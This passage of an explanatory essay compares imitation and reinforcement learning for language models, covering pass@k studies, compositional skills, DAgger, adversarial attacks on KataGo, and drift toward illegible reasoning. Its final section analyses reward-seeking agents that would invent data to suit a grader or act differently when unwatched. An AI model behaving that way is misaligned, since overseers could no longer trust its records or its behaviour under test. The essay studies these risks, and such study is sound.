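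DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program beat it after less than a day of training. A move that differs from the professional's counts as a prediction error even if it is better, so accuracy at predicting experts is a poor measure of strength once a policy can surpass them.

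AlphaGo Zero had advantages that most policies lack. Like AlphaZero, it could search ahead using the exact rules and learn from the moves it found that way, which are more informative than the result of a game alone. Every game of Go also has a winner, however badly both sides play, so the program had successes to learn from on the first day. Opponents have found weaknesses in later Go programs, so AlphaGo Zero's play may also have gaps, despite its strength.

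Language models face a harder search because they have far more possible outputs, and they depend on pretraining to produce any worth rewarding. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that pretraining also keeps the models close to what they already know, because an answer that departs far from it is usually nonsense and fails.

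DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025, is the nearest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero among language models. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first, and rewarded correct final answers and a required layout. This training included no demonstrations of reasoning, though the pretraining text contained plenty of human reasoning. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning became much longer, and it learned to go back and check its own steps.

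R1-Zero also switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, which made the reasoning hard to read. The rewards did not depend on the language of the reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added some examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly lowered accuracy.

### More reliable, or newly able?

R1-Zero's gain could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

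pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. In practice, researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Allowing more attempts can reverse the ranking of two models, as an earlier example showed. It can also reverse the ranking of the same model before and after training. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and that training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

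Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards from checkers, so their results concern only that last stage. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B during training on 2,000 mathematics problems, with 821 others held out.

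| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With many attempts, a model can reach a correct number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the 25 that the starting model had solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes all the tests. On AIME 2024, one starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

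Less varied answers explain part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's, it still did worse than the starting model at large k. Adding a small KL penalty, which could have preserved the starting model's range, made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, a model trained to imitate long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 beat its own starting model at every k, which suggests that it learned new methods from the examples.

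There is strong evidence that, for these models and tasks, training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The broader claim that the starting model sets a limit is harder to test. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could already produce any solution given enough attempts. Any apparent limit therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed, and Yue and colleagues used at most 1,024. If training raises a solution's probability from one in ten million to one in two, it is reasonable to say the model has learned something new.

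### Tasks that the starting model never solved

A fairer test of whether verdicts can add abilities uses problems on which the starting model almost always fails. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built such a test from Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a programming language for it, so the model could not have seen the solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, 12,800 failures would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

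Training with only a pass/fail reward failed because the model produced no correct programs to reinforce. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, but training with partial credit alone also stalled after about 100 steps, with hardly any complete solutions. When they switched from partial credit to the pass/fail reward, the model solved fewer than 1% of problems for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly until it solved all of the test problems.

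The model was shown no solutions at this stage, so its improvement from almost no successes to complete success came from verdicts. But the evaluator first had to give credit for partial progress, which is easy for programs with many tests and much harder for a mathematical proof. The problems also all came from one narrow family. In other tests by Sun and colleagues, trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems and on new combinations of skills, but still struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

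*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a few examples instead of partial credit. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 in mathematics by 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then found problems that each model solved rarely or not at all, had a teacher model write reasoning for 20 of them, and fine-tuned the model on that reasoning before reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the starting models'. The small amount of imitation helped the models produce correct solutions that the verdicts could reward, so the gain can't be credited to the verdicts alone.

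### Combining known skills

A solution can be new even if every step in it is familiar. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether verdicts can teach a model to combine steps it already knows. They invented names for 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or repeating each letter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by fine-tuning. It then had to predict the result of applying two functions in turn, and the only feedback was whether its answer passed or failed. The tests used functions it had not practised combining.

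| Last stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on approved answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The skill the model learned through reinforcement learning on pairs of functions extended imperfectly to longer chains. With an independent 80% chance of applying each function correctly, it would solve 64% of pairs and 51% of chains of three, but it solved only 27% of chains of three. Before this training, more than half of its failures on chains of three came from ignoring the combination altogether, for example by applying only one function. Afterwards, none did, and most came from mistakes in applying an individual function.

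The pass@k results help reconcile these findings with those of Yue and colleagues. As the number of attempts grew, the starting model caught up on single functions and pairs but fell further behind on longer chains. For chains of five functions, the gap grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw no new abilities partly because they used problems that the starting models could already solve with enough attempts, which left little incentive to learn anything new.

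The skill carried over to the number game Countdown. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of them, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker evidence about imitation than it seems, because the fine-tuned model copied its own approved answers, as in STaR, and so also learned from verdicts. The two methods differed in that fine-tuning made many updates on each batch of answers and never directly lowered the probability of a wrong one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar gap in a small model that rewrote strings of symbols. Fine-tuning on approved answers improved the model faster at first but then levelled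 off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Reinforcement learning first made the basic steps reliable, then merged several of them into valid larger steps that the model reused. Neither comparison shows how well a model would do if it copied good examples of combined skills from an outside source.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model found short, valid solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. This is good evidence that verdicts can do more than reinforce answers the model already gave often, though the solutions still used steps it had learned earlier.

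### When combination fails

Training a model on separate skills often doesn't teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately usually became good at each, but failed when a problem needed both. This agrees with the first row of the table above. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills more than practice on individual skills improves performance on combined tasks.

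Even practice on combined tasks can fail. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned the individual parts of some algebra problems, then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. It improved greatly if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples, but otherwise didn't improve at all. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without such examples. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model trained on pairs, which it could sometimes get right, while a model that has never combined anything may never complete a chain of three.

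*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fits this explanation. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combined problems reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%, using half as much training text as the run without a warm-up. Most of the final accuracy therefore came from imitation, and learning from verdicts added the rest.

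Combined practice also helps on more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with four billion parameters solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems alone. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. The form of the combination matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on Countdown could build formulas with new structures. The models first learned formulas that divide the work evenly between two halves, and they continued to struggle when most of the work fell in the right-hand part.

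*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, May 2026) compares reinforcement learning with SFT on four standard tests of whether a model can combine what it has learned in new ways. In one, a model that has learned commands such as "jump twice" and "turn left" has to carry out longer combinations than any in its training. Both methods started from a model already trained on correct examples, so the comparison covers only the training after that. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on all four tests, most clearly on longer combinations. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the longer commands.

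| Training | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.0% | 23.8% |
| SFT, then pass/fail reward | 18.6% | 23.8% |
| SFT, then partial credit for correct parts and structure | 23.9% | 24.4% |

With ten attempts, the advantage almost disappears. The SFT model could already produce most of the right answers, but it often produced sequences common in its training data instead. Yue and colleagues describe the same pattern, although the task here requires new combinations. A better score on new combinations is therefore not enough to show that a model has gained a new ability. A gap that persists over many attempts, as on Yuan and colleagues' longer chains, is stronger evidence.

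### The mathematical results of 2026

AI systems have now solved problems that no human had solved, so they could not have copied the solutions from human demonstrations. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, Anthropic posted a counterexample, found by one of its internal models, that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem.

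These results show that systems built on human text can find solutions people did not already know, but one cannot tell from the proofs which stage of training made them possible. A new proof may combine familiar techniques, which a model can learn from examples, from verdicts or from both. Computer proof checkers confirmed both results. A system that uses such a checker to search through many failed attempts could solve a famous problem with a method its model almost never produces. To credit the verdicts in training, one would need to know how often the same model found the proof before reinforcement learning.

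## Situations that training never reached

Every kind of training leaves gaps. A policy may meet a situation that never came up in training. Its evaluator may have scored only part of its output, such as the final answer but not the reasoning before it. Or the policy may be used where nobody evaluates it.

### How an imitator's errors accumulate

An imitator learns only from situations that its demonstrator got into. A skilled driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of the driver contain little about how to steer back. When the imitator drives, a small steering error can take the car into a position the recordings don't cover, which makes further errors more likely.

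Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong action costs 1, and the imitator errs in a fraction ε of the states that the expert visits. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into unknown territory, where it gets every remaining step wrong. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected cost is at most

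ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

The expected loss is highest if the imitator makes all its mistakes at the first step. The chance of a mistake there is then Tε, and the mistake adds a loss of T, so the expected total is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two totals are about 5 and 10, even though the imitator agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that the learner errs in a fraction ε of the states that it visits itself. It then makes Tε mistakes on average, or 0.1 in the example. To find what they cost, let the learner act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Handing over one step later changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step. If no single disagreement adds more than u to the total cost, then T such changes add at most

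u T ε

When the expert can quickly recover from a mistake, u is small and the total grows in proportion to T. When one mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which trains a learner on the states it reaches. The learner first copies recordings of the expert. It then performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the process repeats. This is still imitation, because the expert supplies every action the learner copies, but the learner's own behaviour determines which situations the data cover.

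Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Policies that copied only the expert's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because nearly all the laps were alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling after 15 rounds. In a version of Super Mario Bros., policies that copied only the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get past one when already up against it. DAgger's policies got stuck during training, were shown the right action by the expert, and learned to get free.

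### When the errors grow more slowly

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation is often suitable for long tasks, though many researchers had for years taken the T² result to mean that it wasn't. The paper analyzes imitators that maximize the log-probability of the expert's actions, as in SFT, and considers whole episodes instead of single steps. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the chance that the imitator departs from it anywhere in an episode depends on the number of demonstrations and the range of policies the imitator could learn, but not on the episode's length. A departure can lose at most the whole episode's reward, so the expected loss of reward grows in proportion to T. Under these conditions, letting the expert correct the learner in the states the learner reaches brings no further guaranteed improvement.

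The result holds only if the imitator can represent the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step. Lost reward can still grow with T² if the imitator uses separate parameters for each step, or with some experts that act at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did not lose a larger share of reward on longer tasks. The result also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that SFT did as well as on-policy distillation when the student could reproduce its expert.

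Robots can be a harder case, because their actions are continuous quantities such as angles and forces, which an imitator never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the physical system is stable by itself. The instability comes from feedback between the system and the imperfect imitator. If this feedback enlarged a deviation of one millimetre by 10% at each step, the deviation would reach almost 14 metres after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that Foster and colleagues' conditions are unsuitable for such control problems. It proposes having the policy commit to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations. Exponential growth is the worst case,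 and the walking robot avoided it even though its actions were also continuous.

### A robot trained both ways

If imitators fail because they have never practised recovering from mistakes, learning by trial and error should help most where recovery matters. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OpenVLA, a model that moves a robot arm based on a camera picture and a written instruction. The task, in a simulator, was to pick up an object and put it in a container. OpenVLA had already been trained on many robot demonstrations, and the researchers added 140 for this task, so the comparison covers only the last stage of training. They then trained one copy to imitate 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program, by which point more data had stopped helping. They trained the other by reinforcement learning, with a small reward for holding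 the right object and a larger one for placing it.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, found that the copy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded about 75% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with about 55% for the imitator. When they repeated the experiment with only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped training early, the imitator did better but still trailed the other copy. The improvement suggests that the original imitator had trained for too long.

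| Conditions | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 82% | 92% |
| New positions, or an object that moves during the task | 46% | 82% |
| New objects, containers or wording | 60% | 75% |
| New tables, textures or visual noise | 74% | 76% |
| Average of the unfamiliar conditions | 62% | 77% |

The gap is widest where the robot has to adjust its movements. Liu and colleagues saw their imitator carry on after missing an object, and keep trying to grasp one it already held. The demonstrations probably contained no such situations. The copy that learned through practice had failed many times, covered more of the workspace, and learned to try again. But practice gave it no more experience with unusual textures than the imitator had, and its advantage almost disappeared on those.

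The experiments cover one task in one simulator. They also didn't include an imitator that received corrections on its own attempts, as in DAgger, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from learning from verdicts and how much from practising in the right situations. Combining the two kinds of training also helped. When Poyarkov and colleagues penalised the policy early in reinforcement learning for moving away from the imitator, it reached the same 77% with half as much practice.

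### Superhuman Go programs with a weakness

A policy that learns by practice trains on the situations its own behaviour leads to, but an opponent can lead it into others. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's parameters.

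The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It won 97.3% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to surpass the best human players, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million per move. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help.

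The mistake probably persisted because it rarely affected who won in self-play. Both sides misjudge a ring of stones in the same way, so neither tries to capture one. The evaluator did not cause the mistake, since the result of every self-play game was correct.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game. But after further training against a version from May 2023, the attacker won 47% of games with a variation of the same trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions and two defences of their own. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. For the other, they trained a new Go program by self-play with a different kind of network, a vision transformer.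 The table shows results for ring attacks that were trained or retrained against each program.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
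| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining protected KataGo well against attacks it had already faced, but only partly against new ones. The last attacker in the nine-round experiment was trained with about a quarter of the computing power used to train its opponent. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of its opponent's computing power, won 81% of games when the retrained KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

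The variations on the ring look nearly the same to a human player, and the same defence works against all of them. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule. The program with a different network lost too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. They reason that an opponent with the same strengths and habits gives a program little reason to explore unusual positions, and they suggest training against more varied opponents.

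### Output that nobody scored

Verdicts often cover only part of what a policy produces. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs at Facebook to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each program had private values for the items and scored points for what it obtained. The programs first imitated 5,808 conversations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning. When both sides of a conversation kept learning, their messages moved away from human English. Facebook's *Deal or no deal* says the agents developed their own language for negotiating. One exchange included the phrase "balls have zero to me to me" (Poetry Foundation, 2017).

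Some of this language probably served a purpose. Both programs scored nothing if they recorded different deals, so their messages had to convey enough for them to agree. But the score did not favor English over any other code that both programs could use. The repeated "to me" may have stood for a quantity, or it may have been a harmless pattern that training never discouraged. Researchers could test this by deleting the repetitions and checking whether the programs reach worse deals.

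Lewis and colleagues prevented most of the drift by freezing one of the two programs after it had learned to imitate people, and by adding one step of imitation after every four steps of reinforcement learning. Imitation can limit drift because it scores every word. The resulting program averaged 7.1 points to the frozen imitator's 4.2. It did less well with people, averaging 4.3 to their 5.0, partly because a third of those conversations ended without a deal.

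The same question arises for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning can change freely as long as the answers stay right. In a mild case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 study of 14 models by Jose, reports that some often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then gave clear answers. It found that Claude models wrote more legibly.

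OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* argues that this is drift, since repeating a word is hardly an efficient shorthand. But *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites Jose's finding that models did considerably worse when the illegible parts were removed, which suggests that the odd text was useful.

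If deleting a model's strange words makes it perform worse, this shows that the model relies on them, but not that they carry meaning. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of every word in a successful attempt, including words that contributed nothing. A model that has often written strange words before finding an answer may come to depend on them, much as a person may think better while pacing. In a discussion of *Towards a typology of strange LLM chains of thought*, one commenter with a forthcoming paper on the subject favours an explanation of this kind. Deleting the words also leaves the model with text unlike anything it wrote in training, which alone could make it perform worse.

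Sullivan and Koller measured how training affects the legibility of reasoning in three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained copies on school mathematics, either by SFT on written solutions or by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer. Other small models then received part of a copy's reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the copy's answer. Reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after SFT for Llama and Gemma, but hardly differed for Qwen.

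Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had solved fewer than one in ten and had more to learn. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Copies of Llama and Gemma from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained by SFT did, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from three small models and one set of problems. Muddled reasoning in ordinary English would also make an answer harder to guess.

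Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They define drift as the KL divergence of the model's reasoning and answers from those that people would write, so becoming more accurate than people counts as drift, even if the model reasons in plain English. For example, if people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, the divergence grows without limit as the model's probability of those wrong answers approaches zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the best reasoning has to be illegible.

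### When there is no evaluator

A thought experiment is the best way to approach the remaining gap. An agent keeps the records of a remote weather station. The agency that ran the station has closed, and nobody will ever read the records or score the agent again. Then a thermometer breaks, which never happened in training.

An agent that pursues a goal keeps pursuing it without an evaluator, because the goal doesn't depend on being scored. If it learned to keep accurate records, it leaves the temperature blank, but if it learned to keep complete records, it makes up a plausible number. Both goals earned the same verdicts while every instrument worked, so this is the same problem as the CoinRun agent's and has little to do with the evaluator's absence.

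A reward-seeker's behaviour depends on whether it expects a score. If it is certain that none will come, its motive gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, and older habits probably take over. But suppose it sees a 1% chance that someone will grade the records later, and expects 10 points for careful work and 4 for careless work. The expected scores are 0.1 and 0.04, so it would still choose careful work, as it would at any chance above zero, unless it had a competing reason not to. If it counted the extra effort of careful work as a loss of one point, it would work carefully only if the chance of a grade exceeded one in six. It would also try to suit the grader it expected, and would invent a missing temperature reading if it thought the grader checked only for blanks.

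An imitator does what its demonstrators would have done. If nine in ten of the station's staff left a blank when an instrument failed and the rest guessed, the imitator does the same in roughly those proportions. It has no reason of its own to act differently when watched, but if the examples show staff working less carefully when the supervisor was away, and the imitator can tell that nobody is there, it may become careless too. If the examples include nothing like a broken thermometer, its behavior is hard to predict, and its errors can accumulate.

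A language model may combine all three, since it has imitated people who pursued goals and people who wanted good marks, and has then learned from verdicts. Situations without a training score are also common, since most conversations with a finished chatbot never receive one. Developers can't observe a model's unwatched behavior without watching it, so their tests depend on what the model believes, as the measurements of reward-seeking in o3 did. A model that suspects a hidden test may behave as it did in training.
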